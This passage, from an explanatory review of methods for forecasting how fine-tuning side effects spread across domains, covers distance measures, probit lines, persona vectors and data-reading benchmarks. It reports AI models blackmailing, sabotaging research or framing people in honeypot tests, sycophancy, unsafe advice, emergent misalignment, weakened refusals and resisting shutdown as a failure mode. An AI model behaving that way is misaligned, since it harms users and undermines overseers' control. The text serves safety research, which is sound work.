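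They tested the method on sentiment analysis (judging whether a review is positive) with 23 kinds of reviews, and on part-of-speech tagging with 8 kinds of English text. Besides the ordinary A-distance, they tried a version in which the domain classifier takes the trained model's last layer as input instead of the text. They also tried forecasting from the drop in the model's confidence, after using data from the original domain to correct the confidence scores. The table gives the average error of each forecast in percentage points.

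| Forecast based on | Sentiment | Tagging | Sentiment, with added tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in other domains | 5.20 | 1.06 | 4.35 |
| A-distance between texts | 2.51 | 1.24 | 4.35 |
| A-distance in the last layer | 2.15 | 0.89 | 4.60 |
| Drop in corrected confidence | 2.67 | 1.12 | 2.81 |

For sentiment, each distance cut the error by more than half. The last-layer version also reduced the largest error from 12.8 points to 4.6. For tagging, always guessing the average loss was already accurate to about a point, which left little room for improvement, and the ordinary A-distance did worse than that.

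For the last column, Elsahar and Gallé deliberately tried to break the method by putting one tag at the start of every review from the original domain and a different tag at the start of every review from the new one. The tags had nothing to do with sentiment, but they let the domain classifier separate any two domains perfectly. Every pair then had the maximum A-distance, and the forecasts were no better than the average. The last-layer version failed too, mainly when the sentiment model had few layers, since deeper models partly learned to ignore the tags. Chat data could cause a similar error if one dataset used bullet points and another did not.

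Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, compared 12 measures on about 130 pairs of domains, using a small pretrained language model. These are the correlations of four of them with the loss of accuracy:

| Measure | Tagging | Finding names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary overlap | −0.44 | −0.46 | −0.57 |
| Difference in word frequencies (Jensen–Shannon) | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
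| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Cosine distance between representations | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

The correlations for word overlap are negative because domains that share more words are closer. No measure was best on all three tasks, and counting words did about as well as training a classifier. Kashyap and colleagues also found that many texts were as close to another dataset as to their own, so a dataset may mix several domains, and the distance between two datasets may be an average over them.

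Like the distances described earlier, these measures are limited for forecasting behavior because they ignore the responses and have the same value in both directions.

### Comparing tasks instead of texts

In *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020) used the tasks' correct answers as well as their inputs to predict transfer. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on one task and then on a second, and measured whether training on the first improved performance on the second. They did this for all 1,056 ordered pairs of 33 tasks, which covered classification, question answering and labeling the words in a sentence.

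To predict the results, they computed a "task embedding" for each task. They fine-tuned BERT on the task, ran the training examples through it, and calculated the gradient of each correct answer's log-probability with respect to each weight. They then squared these gradients and averaged them over the examples, which gives one number per weight that is large if the task is sensitive to that weight. Two tasks count as similar if their lists of numbers have a high cosine similarity. This method requires one training run per task instead of one per pair of tasks. For comparison, they also computed a "text embedding", which averages BERT's internal representations of the inputs and ignores the answers.

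The table shows the rank each method gave to the best of the 32 possible first tasks, averaged over the second tasks, when the second task had at most 1,000 training examples. Random ranking would average 16.5.

| Ranking method | Classification | Question answering | Labeling words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of first dataset | 9.8 | 13.6 | 20.3 |
| Text embedding | 8.6 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| Task embedding | 8.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
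| Both embeddings | 8.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

Including the answers helped most for word-labeling tasks, where many of the datasets use the same newspaper text and differ mainly in what the model has to label. But neither embedding predicted that word-labeling tasks would be the best preparation for DROP, a difficult reading comprehension test. Training on part-of-speech tagging greatly improved performance on DROP when there was little DROP data, which was one of the largest effects.

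Task embeddings can show that two tasks depend on the same weights, but not whether the tasks push those weights in the same direction, because squaring a gradient removes its sign. This is a further drawback for safety, since training a model to refuse dangerous requests and training it to comply with them could produce similar embeddings.

### Accuracy on the line

Learning theory guarantees that a model's accuracy in two domains will differ by no more than some measure of the distance between them, but this is rarely useful as a forecast. For example, if a model is 80% accurate in one domain and the distance is 0.3, its accuracy in the other could be anything from 50% to 100%.

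In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and plotted each one's accuracy in a new domain against its accuracy in the original domain. For many pairs of domains, the points fell almost exactly on one line, regardless of model type, amount of training data or training time. The line had an R² of 0.997 for 1,060 classifiers of small photographs tested on a second set collected in much the same way, and 0.984 for 162 classifiers of satellite images tested on images from later years.

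The lines appear after a probit transformation of both accuracies. The probit of a percentage is the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left. The probit of 50% is 0, of 84% about 1, and of 98% about 2. The transformation stretches the ends of the scale, so the step from 98% to 99% becomes larger than the step from 50% to 51%.

Miller and colleagues use a simplified case to show how a line can arise. Suppose that the inputs form two round clouds, one for each class, centered at m and −m, and that σ is the spread of each cloud. A linear classifier scores an input by its inner product with a list of weights w, scaled to length 1. The probit of its accuracy is then (w · m)/σ. In the new domain, the center m shrinks by a factor c and moves by u in a random direction, the other center moves the opposite way, and the spread grows by a factor k. The new probit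 is

(c/k) × (w · m)/σ + (w · u)/(kσ)

The first term is the old probit multiplied by c/k, and c/k is the same for every classifier. The second term is close to zero when the inputs have many dimensions, because a random direction is almost at right angles to w. All the classifiers therefore lie near a line with slope c/k. If c is 0.7 and k is 1, a classifier with 84% accuracy in the original domain has about 76% accuracy in the new one.

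The argument fails if the move to the new domain is not random with respect to the model. For example, a model pretrained on broader data might already have learned something about that domain and do better than the line predicts. This happened with wildlife camera photographs, where pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch. On the small photographs and the satellite images, pretrained models stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch after fine-tuning.

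Other changes of domain produced no useful line. On tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data, models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, to 95%. Adding random noise to photographs gave an R² of only 0.44, although it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs. A forecaster can't reliably tell in advance whether a new pair of domains will have a line, so they have to test several models in both.

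### From accuracy to unwanted behavior

Mukherjee and colleagues replaced accuracy with a behavior rate. Their equation is

probit(out-of-domain rate) = a + b × probit(in-domain rate)

The intercept a sets the out-of-domain rate when half of the in-domain responses show the behavior. The slope b sets how quickly the out-of-domain rate rises as the in-domain rate does. Here is an invented pair of domains with a = −0.5 and b = 0.8:

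| In-domain rate | Its probit | −0.5 + 0.8 × probit | Forecast out-of-domain rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | −1.53 | 6% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | 31% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.53 | 70% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.36 | 91% |

Assuming a fixed ratio of out-of-domain to in-domain rates would give different forecasts. When the in-domain rate is 50%, the out-of-domain rate is 62% as large. Applying that ratio to an in-domain rate of 90% would give an out-of-domain rate of 56% instead of 70%.

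The researchers fine-tuned five chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two Qwen2.5 models, Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Falcon Mamba, which has a different architecture from the others. For unsafe behavior, they trained on bad advice about either medicine or extreme sports, then tested on both subjects and on cooking, cybersecurity, do-it-yourself projects and social situations. For sycophancy, they trained on either legal or medical conversations in which the assistant agrees with a user's mistaken belief, then tested on both subjects and on finance, security and sports. This gave 18 pairs of domains.

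The researchers varied the learning rate by a factor of up to a million, so the runs ranged from hardly changing the model to changing it a great deal. On the larger Qwen model, they also varied the batch size, the number of examples, the number of passes through them, and weight decay, which penalizes large weights. They discarded any evaluation in which at least a quarter of the responses were incoherent.

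Each of the 14 pairs in the main comparison has an R² of at least 0.9 when all five models are pooled. The wide range of learning rates makes such a high value easier to reach, because the data include models with almost none of the behavior in either domain and models with a lot of it in both. Even so, it's notable that models from different developers lie near the same line.

In the larger Qwen model, changing the size of the LoRA adapter or the weight decay changed the slope by no more than 0.13. These settings reduced unsafe advice on other subjects mainly by making the model learn less of the bad medical advice, so developers can't expect to confine a behavior to its domain by adjusting them.

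### How accurate is the forecast for a new model?

Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's out-of-domain rates from a line fitted to the other models. The table gives fuller results from these held-out tests.

| Measure | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Median R², one model left out | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Tests with R² below zero | 7 of 50 | 0 of 40 |
| Median R², one model family left out | 0.65 | 0.92 |
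| Typical error, one model left out | 10.1 points | 9.9 points |

Typical forecast errors are almost the same for sycophancy and unsafe advice, although R² is much higher for sycophancy. The gap in R² may mostly reflect a narrower range of out-of-domain rates for unsafe advice. A developer can use forecasts with errors of about 10 points to tell whether a behavior will be rare or common in another domain, but not to show that its rate will stay below 5%.

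OLMo was the main exception, and a developer could not have predicted this from the other models' results. After training on extreme sports, OLMo's unsafe medical advice increased with its unsafe sports advice at a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. A line fitted to those models would overstate the increase for OLMo. The worst R², −6.81, came from forecasting OLMo's cooking advice after the same training. The typical error was 14.3 points, and OLMo's cooking rates varied so little that even moderate errors produced a very low R².

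The sycophancy result may be less impressive than it looks. In most of those experiments, the out-of-domain rate was close to the in-domain rate, so assuming the same rate everywhere would probably have worked nearly as well. In the published examples from law and medicine, the user gives a name and then states a false belief. If the other subjects use the same format, they may hardly count as new domains.

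Each line also depends on the judge. A second judge, using the stricter standard of the original emergent misalignment study, classed 4.3% of the same medical and do-it-yourself responses as unsafe, compared with 25.4% under the main standard. The rates followed a line under either standard, but a and b have to come from the same judge that scores the new model.

Most importantly, every new pair of domains needs its own calibration. A line fitted to spread from medical advice to cooking doesn't provide the values of a and b for spread from medical advice to tax planning. To find those, a developer must fine-tune several models on medical advice, with a wide range of in-domain rates, and test them on tax questions. The same models can be tested on many domains, but covering every ordered pair of ten domains still requires 90 lines. The method therefore saves work for a developer who repeatedly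 fine-tunes new models on the same kind of data. It can't predict spread to a domain that wasn't tested during calibration.

In principle, a distance measure could fill this gap by estimating a and b for an untested pair. Mukherjee and colleagues did not try this, and 18 pairs built from so few subjects would be a small sample for fitting such a model.

### Which layers the training changes

The slope did depend on which layers were trained. Training only the last three layers of each model gave a lower slope than training only the first three, for all ten pairs of domains with unsafe advice. From medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, for example, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Slopes generally fell as the trained layers moved deeper into the network.

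A lower slope doesn't guarantee less spread, because the intercept may differ too. The researchers therefore compared the out-of-domain rates of runs whose in-domain rates were within 2 percentage points of each other. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of 2 points, but many of these models had barely learned the behavior. In the 376 comparisons where both models gave unsafe advice at least half the time in-domain, the median reduction was 28 points, and training the last layers gave the lower out-of-domain rate 94% of the time.

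Sycophancy spread equally far whichever layers the researchers trained, but the pattern did reappear in an ordinary reading comprehension task, which suggests that it isn't specific to unsafe advice or caused by the judge. Its cause is unknown. Adding an "unsafe" direction to the activations had the strongest effect in the middle layers, and the slope didn't fall steadily from early to late layers. The pattern means that a forecasting line calibrated by training the whole model may be wrong for a model in which only some layers change.

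### When training far from the test works better

Training a model on situations similar to a test doesn't always make it behave well on that test, so distance alone doesn't determine how well training transfers. Anthropic found this with its Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested them on "honeypots", fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, took the unethical option 22% of the time.

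The researchers first generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant turned down the unethical option. This only lowered the rate to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instruction before training. In these responses, the assistant still turned down the option but was more likely to discuss the ethics of the choice.

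A third dataset was much less like the test. In it, a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, without using tools or facing any temptation itself.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Unethical choices in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
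| The same, larger dataset | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best result from similar scenarios with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior, ahead of the models trained on either size of scenario dataset. Training on similar scenarios showed the same weakness in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included artificial honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with newer methods.

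A forecast based on the distance between prompts would have ranked these datasets in the wrong order. It would also have been the same for the two sets of similar scenarios, which had the same kind of prompts and the acceptable choice in every response. The difference between 15% and 3% came from the reasons given in the responses. The responses mattered in the advice data too. In the last step of producing that data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the trained model still made unethical choices 19% of the time.

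That last figure suggests that closeness to the test still matters. Without the rewriting, both kinds of data had responses produced with an instruction to behave ethically, and the similar scenarios led to a rate of 3%, compared with 19% for the distant data. The comparison is rough, because the instructions differed and there were about ten times as many tokens of similar scenarios. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, adding unused tools and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat requests made the model improve slightly faster on the honeypots, which also involve tools. The evidence therefore shows that the content of the responses can outweigh a large difference in distance, but not that distant data is better in general. None of the measures based on inputs alone can detect this effect of response content.

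The result also suggests that a line fitted on one dataset may not hold for another. The larger scenario dataset and the advice dataset produced nearly the same rate on the honeypots but different results on the broader assessment, so no single line predicting the assessment result from the honeypot rate could have fitted both models. Mukherjee and colleagues used only one source of data for each behavior and training domain, so they did not test whether a line holds when the dataset changes. Until someone does, a developer who rewrites the responses should recalibrate the line, even if the prompts stay the same.

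## Can the data's trace inside the model reveal side effects before training?

Forecasts based on distances between prompts ignore the responses. A developer with access to a model's activations can account for the responses by running complete training examples through the original model without updating its weights. The activations may show that the data would push the model toward a trait that isn't explicit in any single example. Researchers have used these activations to make forecasts in several ways.

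### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in activation space that represents a trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, used the same basic recipe to extract vectors for dozens of values:

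1. Write system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that ask for the trait, and others that ask for its opposite.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of prompt, and have a second model discard answers that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction.
3. Average the activations over each group of answers, and subtract the average without the trait from the average with it. This gives one vector per layer.
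4. Keep the layer where adding the vector to the model's activations, known as steering, changes its behavior most on new questions.

The recipe doesn't work for every trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the recipe failed to extract some directions, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model could be used instead. A vector extracted before fine-tuning must also keep its meaning afterward. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that it does, since vectors from early in an Olmo model's pretraining still steered the finished chat model.

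To forecast the effect of a dataset, a developer compares each training response with the response the model would have written itself:

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, x is a prompt, y is the training response, y′ is the model's own response, and a is the activation at the chosen layer. If the average over the dataset is positive, training should strengthen the trait.

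Suppose that activations consist of only two numbers, and that they average (4, 3) with the trait and (1, −1) without it. The difference is (3, 4), and scaling it to length 1 gives v = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the model's own answers to a set of medical questions average (1, 1). Two datasets with these same questions could then score as follows:

| Dataset | Average activation | Minus the model's own | Projection difference |
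|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice | (2, 3) | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Good advice | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | −0.2 |

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this formula is a simplified version of the gradient account. By the chain rule, a training example's effect on the trait at a test prompt is proportional to v · Mg, where g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. The matrix M describes how a weight update that moves the activations on the training example also moves them on the test prompt. Because M takes a lot of compute to calculate, the simplified version replaces it with the identity matrix, which assumes that the activations on every input move in the same way. It also ignores the curvature of the loss and replaces g with the difference between the two responses' activations.

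With these shortcuts, scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, the full gradient method. But removing M also removes the test prompt from the formula. The forecast is a single number per trait, so it may indicate that a dataset will make a model more sycophantic, but not whether the sycophancy will appear in legal advice, in Hindi or everywhere.

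### How well do projections predict trait shifts?

Runjin Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then expressed the trait. Measuring that movement requires the fine-tuned model, so the correlation shows that the vectors can measure traits but doesn't show that they can forecast them. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses similar directions to track a model at each checkpoint, which can warn a developer during training but not before it.

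Kowal and colleagues tested whether projection differences can rank the examples within a dataset. They mixed harmless examples with equal numbers of flawed ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. When they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model, a judge rated its answers as much less evil. Projection differences often worked about as well as influence functions, although a slower method combining persona vectors with gradients did best on all four datasets. Ranking examples helps developers clean data, but they could rank them correctly and still not know how much the whole dataset would change the model.

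Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, forecast the effects of a real training stage. They calculated the dot products between activation differences on Olmo 3's DPO preference data and directions for various values. The dot products predicted how much each value changed during DPO, with a Spearman correlation of 0.741. This is a good result for a forecast from data alone, but it comes from one dataset and one model. In a longer account, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, they caution that confounders can affect such predictions.

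In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) report one experiment in which this approach succeeded and one in which it failed. In the first, they fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extreme one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. For mathematics, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In all four subjects, the datasets' projections onto the original model's vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism also rose with wrongness. A developer could have used these projections to identify the more dangerous datasets before training.

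A simpler measurement also predicted misalignment. The less probability the original model gave to the wrong answers compared with the correct ones, the more misaligned it became after training. The correlation was stronger than 0.8 in every subject, though each subject had only a handful of datasets.

In the second experiment, the researchers taught the model false versions of 12 facts that it already knew, using two datasets for each fact. They generated the first by instructing a model to assert the false version and never admit that it was false, and the second by giving the model a coherent story in which the false version was true. They removed these prompts before training. For 11 of the 12 facts, the first dataset caused more misalignment. Yet the two datasets had similar projections on all eight persona vectors, including the one for evil. The projections could therefore be used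 to detect the falsehood, but not to predict which dataset would cause more misalignment.

The original model's disbelief in the false fact could not have distinguished the datasets either, because both taught that same fact. The difference was related to how strongly the model still represented the true fact after fine-tuning, which a forecaster cannot measure before training.

### Manipulating Data Features

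Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, describe a method that needs no examples of a trait and its opposite. Manipulating Data Features (MDF) imitates training by adding the dataset's average activation to the model while it answers test questions:

1. Run every training example through the original model and record the activation at its last token in each layer.
2. Average these activations over the dataset to get a vector h for each layer.
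3. While the model answers a test question, change each layer's activation from a to a + αh, where α is a scaling factor.
4. Sample answers and use the rate of the unwanted behavior as the forecast.

For example, if a is (1, 2), h is (0.5, −1) and α is 2, the new activation is (2, 0).

Wang and colleagues tested MDF on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that never mentions it. In the panda dataset, a model told to love pandas wrote the responses, which only extended lists of numbers. Similar datasets came from models told to love Ronald Reagan, New York City or the UK. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on each dataset, asked it to name its favorite animal, leader or place, and counted how often it named the target. A GPT-4o judge that read the data predicted none of the changes.

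| Target | Before training (%) | MDF forecast (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

MDF forecast increases of 7 to 13 points for all four targets. The forecasts for pandas and the UK were within about 4 points of the real changes, but Reagan actually rose 89 points and New York fell 72. The average error was 40.5 points, compared with 43 points for forecasting a 10-point rise every time.

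MDF did better at telling biased data from ordinary data. On a control dataset for each target, its forecasts stayed close enough to the starting rate that Wang and colleagues counted them as no change. Their threshold varied by model and task, and they also counted small changes after training as zero, so the published figures don't show any small errors in the forecasts.

The control data also helps explain the New York result. Fine-tuning on it lowered the preference for New York from 75.8% to 0.8%, further than fine-tuning on the biased data did. Most of the fall therefore came from fine-tuning in general, and the bias in the data may have slightly offset it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern. When researchers fine-tuned models on data with no intended preference, initially stronger preferences fluctuated more, with correlations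 of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. The starting rate of 75.8% therefore suggested that the preference might be unstable, but MDF cannot use the starting rate.

### Choosing the scaling factor

An MDF forecast depends heavily on α. The main text of *From Data to Behavior* describes trying values from 0 to 8 and choosing "the best result". If "best" meant closest to the measured outcome, the method would not be a forecast, because nobody knows the outcome before training. The appendix describes a different rule, which is to use the largest α at which the model still writes coherently, so that the hidden trait shows as strongly as possible. A developer could apply that rule before training.

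Results for harmful answers suggest that Wang and colleagues followed the second rule. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on two sets of harmless instructions, one with examples about safety and one without. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to 200 adversarial prompts.

| | Data with safety topics | Data without safety topics |
|---|---|---|
| α = −2 | 48.00 | 40.35 |
| α = −1 | 46.00 | 41.00 |
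| α = 0 (original model) | 40.75 | 40.75 |
| α = 1 | 43.25 | 46.90 |
| α = 2 | 47.25 | 52.10 |
| α = 3 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| After real training | 41.85 | 44.85 |

The published forecasts use α = 2, although α = 1 would have been more accurate in both columns. At α = 3, the model's output broke down.

This rule makes MDF overestimate some risks and miss others. Setting α to 0 returns the original model's rate, so a search for the strongest expression of a trait can never forecast a fall below that rate, and could not have given the right answer for New York. In the first column, subtracting the data's average activation raised the unsafe rate about as much as adding it did, so some of the forecast increase may come from disturbing the model rather than from what it would learn from the data.

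A fair test would tune α on some datasets and apply it unchanged to others. It would also need datasets in which only some examples carry a bias, because all the examples in each biased dataset came from a model with the same bias. If only 5% of a dataset carried a bias, averaging would dilute the signal. MDF is still worth testing further because it took only 10% to 27% of the GPU time that fine-tuning did.

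### From one value to another

Liu and colleagues forecast the effects of training a model to follow a value, rather than the effects of training it on a particular dataset. For example, a developer who trains a model to give honest feedback may want to know whether it will also become more willing to disagree with experts, or less careful with a distressed user. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and generated 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions. A judge model scored how well each action followed each value.

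Let a be a model's average score on a value before training and a′ its score afterward. The generalization score is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap, so it counts as 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 loses half of the starting level, so it counts as −0.5. Scores range from −1 to 1. Liu's earlier *May Research Note*, which covered nine values, used the formula for rises on falls too. That formula can produce extreme scores when a model already follows a value almost perfectly, and it gave scores as low as −6.2 on one of the larger matrices.

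Only 49 of the values had enough preference data for training, so the transfer matrix has 49 rows and 66 columns. The researchers measured it eight times, once for each combination of four Olmo and Qwen models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and two training methods. The methods were DPO on 4,000 preference pairs per value and supervised training on 5,000 synthetic examples per value.

They then compared five ways to represent a value as a vector. With each one, they predicted that training on one value would strengthen another if the two values' vectors had a high cosine similarity.

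| Predictor | What represents a value |
|---|---|
| Description embedding | A text-embedding model's vector for the value's written definition |
| Behavior embedding | The same model's vectors for responses that follow the value, minus those for responses that oppose it |
| Persona vector | The corresponding difference in the language model's own activations |
| Gradient | The average direction in which DPO on those responses would push the activations |
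| Weight difference | The difference in weights between two copies fine-tuned on the two kinds of responses |

The best activation-based methods reached a Spearman correlation of 0.45 with the measured scores, compared with 0.05 for written descriptions. Values that sound alike therefore do not necessarily strengthen each other in training. The forecasts were not fitted to the transfer matrix, so 0.45 is a more realistic estimate of accuracy than a correlation from a fitted line. It is still only moderate, and would leave many side effects ranked in the wrong order.

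The researchers extracted the vectors from general examples of each value. Using the real DPO training pairs instead improved persona vectors only slightly, which could have been due to chance, and made gradients worse. General examples are convenient for a developer who has not yet collected data. However, they would give the same forecast for two datasets that teach the same value, even though Kutasov and colleagues found that the reasons given in the responses can greatly change how far training transfers.

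Matrices from earlier models were much more accurate predictors than persona vectors. When two models were trained the same way, their matrices correlated at 0.87 to 0.94. The correlation between DPO and supervised training was 0.58 to 0.69. A developer with a complete matrix from an older model would do better to reuse it than to compare persona vectors, if the data and training method stay the same. The vectors are more useful for values that nobody has trained on yet.

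Persona vectors also gave some information about combinations of values. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on 64 sets of six values. They inserted an answer that violated those values into test conversations, as if the model had given it, and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models returned more often when the persona vectors in their set were more alike, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation for similarity between the values' written descriptions was 0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero.

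### Why a symmetric similarity misses one-way effects

The cosine similarity of two vectors, like the distance between two languages, is the same in either order, so a forecast based only on it would predict the same effect in both directions. Suppose training on crisis support raises attention to distress by 0.5, while training on attention to distress raises crisis support by only 0.1. Even a forecast of their average, 0.3, for both effects would miss each by 0.2.

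Liu and colleagues estimated how much asymmetry matters by making each matrix symmetric and correlating the result with the original. The average correlation was 0.89, the highest any symmetric predictor could reach. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between the two directions of each pair. Effects between values are much more symmetric than transfer between languages in Longpre and colleagues' matrix, so asymmetry explains only a small part of why the forecasts fall far short of perfect.

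A bigger problem may be that similarity inside the model doesn't match similarity in behavior. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes 24 copies of a Qwen model, each fine-tuned on a different trait. Some traits were opposites in behavior, but the average shifts in activations had a positive cosine similarity in all 276 pairs, largely because about half of each shift was common to all the fine-tuned models. This may affect persona vectors less, since subtracting opposite responses removes much of what the responses have in common. But a low similarity may not mean that training on one trait will weaken another.

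### Comparing preferred and rejected responses

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what a preference dataset would teach a model, without choosing in advance which trait to look for. They analyzed Dolci, an open collection of preference pairs, using sparse autoencoder features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They grouped features that tend to be active together, then looked for groups that appear more often in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones.

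In rough outline, the comparison gives each pair +1 if only the preferred response contains a feature, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise. If 40 of 100 pairs on some topic score +1 and 10 score −1, the average is 0.3. If the average on all other topics is 0.1, the topic's own effect is 0.2. This subtraction matters because preferred responses may be longer and so contain more of almost every feature.

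Bhalla and colleagues applied this idea in two ways. In the feature-conditioned view, they start from a group of response features and find the parts of the dataset that reward it. In the prompt-conditioned view, they start from a type of prompt and find the features that the data rewards in responses to it. The second view can show whether a dataset rewards refusing only dangerous requests or also harmless requests for advice.

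They then trained the model with DPO and compared the forecasts with the changes in its sampled responses. R² was 0.9 for the feature-conditioned view and 0.58 for the prompt-conditioned view. The prompt-conditioned forecasts were less accurate partly because many of the prompt types made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to have a noticeable effect.

An R² of 0.9 is much higher than the results for values, but the task was easier. The researchers sampled responses to prompts from Dolci, so the figure mainly measures in-domain change. The forecasts and outcomes were also in different units, so R² probably measures how well a fitted line describes the points, not how accurately the method forecasts the size of a change.

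The safety forecast is more relevant to how far a trained behavior generalizes. The analysis found many pairs in Dolci where the preferred response complied with an unsafe request, which suggested that training would weaken refusal. After DPO, the model refused fewer harmful requests on standard safety benchmarks, and so did three other models with up to 70 billion parameters. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so the data seems to have made them less likely to refuse in general.

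The prompt-conditioned view also flagged narrower problems, including flattery in answers about speculative physics and made-up links in answers on sensitive topics. Both became more common after DPO. However, DPO changed the model only slightly on general tests of sycophancy, perhaps because the model was already very sycophantic. The researchers chose these cases by searching the results for striking examples, so it is unclear how many similar forecasts would have been wrong.

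### What each method has to be told

| Method | Planned data | What the developer must supply | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection difference | Required | A named trait, with prompts for it and its opposite | A score for the trait |
| MDF | Required | Test questions, a judge and a scaling factor | A behavior rate |
| Value representations | Not required | The value to train, the value of concern, and examples of both | A ranking of effects |
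| Feature comparison | Preference pairs required | A trained sparse autoencoder, but no named trait | Features likely to change, and on which prompts |

The first three methods can forecast only side effects that someone has already thought to look for. Before researchers discovered emergent misalignment, a developer preparing to train on insecure code would have had little reason to measure the data against a vector for evil, or to test MDF with questions about the Nazis. Feature comparison could in principle have revealed the problem, but someone would still have had to notice the relevant group among many.

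A developer could get around this by checking the data against a large library of traits. Each persona vector has to be extracted only once per model, and comparing it with further datasets takes little compute. Liu and colleagues extracted vectors for 266 values that had appeared in real conversations with Claude, so a library of that size is practical. With so many vectors, some would score high on any dataset by chance. The developer would therefore need to score harmless datasets too, to learn how high a projection has to be before it is worth investigating.

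## Can people or AI models foresee side effects by reading the data?

Forecasting from activations requires access to a model's internals, which outside auditors and customers who fine-tune a commercial model usually lack. A reader needs only the training data and may notice things that a persona vector misses, such as an educational reason for writing vulnerable code. But the reader still has to guess how the fine-tuned model will generalize, and emergent misalignment surprised experts.

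*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley and his colleagues surveyed experts before publishing that result and found that it was highly unexpected. In the supplement to the Nature version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley's team write that to their knowledge nobody had predicted this type of behavior. Asking people beforehand matters because a surprising result can seem obvious once it is known. But a survey about one result can't show how well experts forecast in general, particularly when researchers are more likely to publish results that surprise them. A fair test needs many datasets, including some without side effects.

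### The questions in AlignmentForecastBench

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues released AlignmentForecastBench, a test with more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning would make a failure more common. Each question combines one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 failure modes, such as deception, sycophancy or resisting shutdown.

Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one failure in one subject. In one, an assistant gives confident market forecasts without mentioning uncertainty, and in another it invents medical statistics. The researchers kept only examples that an AI monitor did not flag as unsafe. Six more datasets contain accurate answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two real collections of training data, Dolci and UltraChat. In most of these 16, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples with bad ones.

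Each model answered 200 multiple-choice questions testing for a given failure, both before and after fine-tuning. One of the four answers to each question shows the failure. In a question about sycophancy, for example, a user plans to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the sycophantic answer is to praise the plan. The model answered each question 20 times, and its score is the share of its answers that showed the failure.

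A failure counts as "emerged" if the rise in this score meets two conditions:

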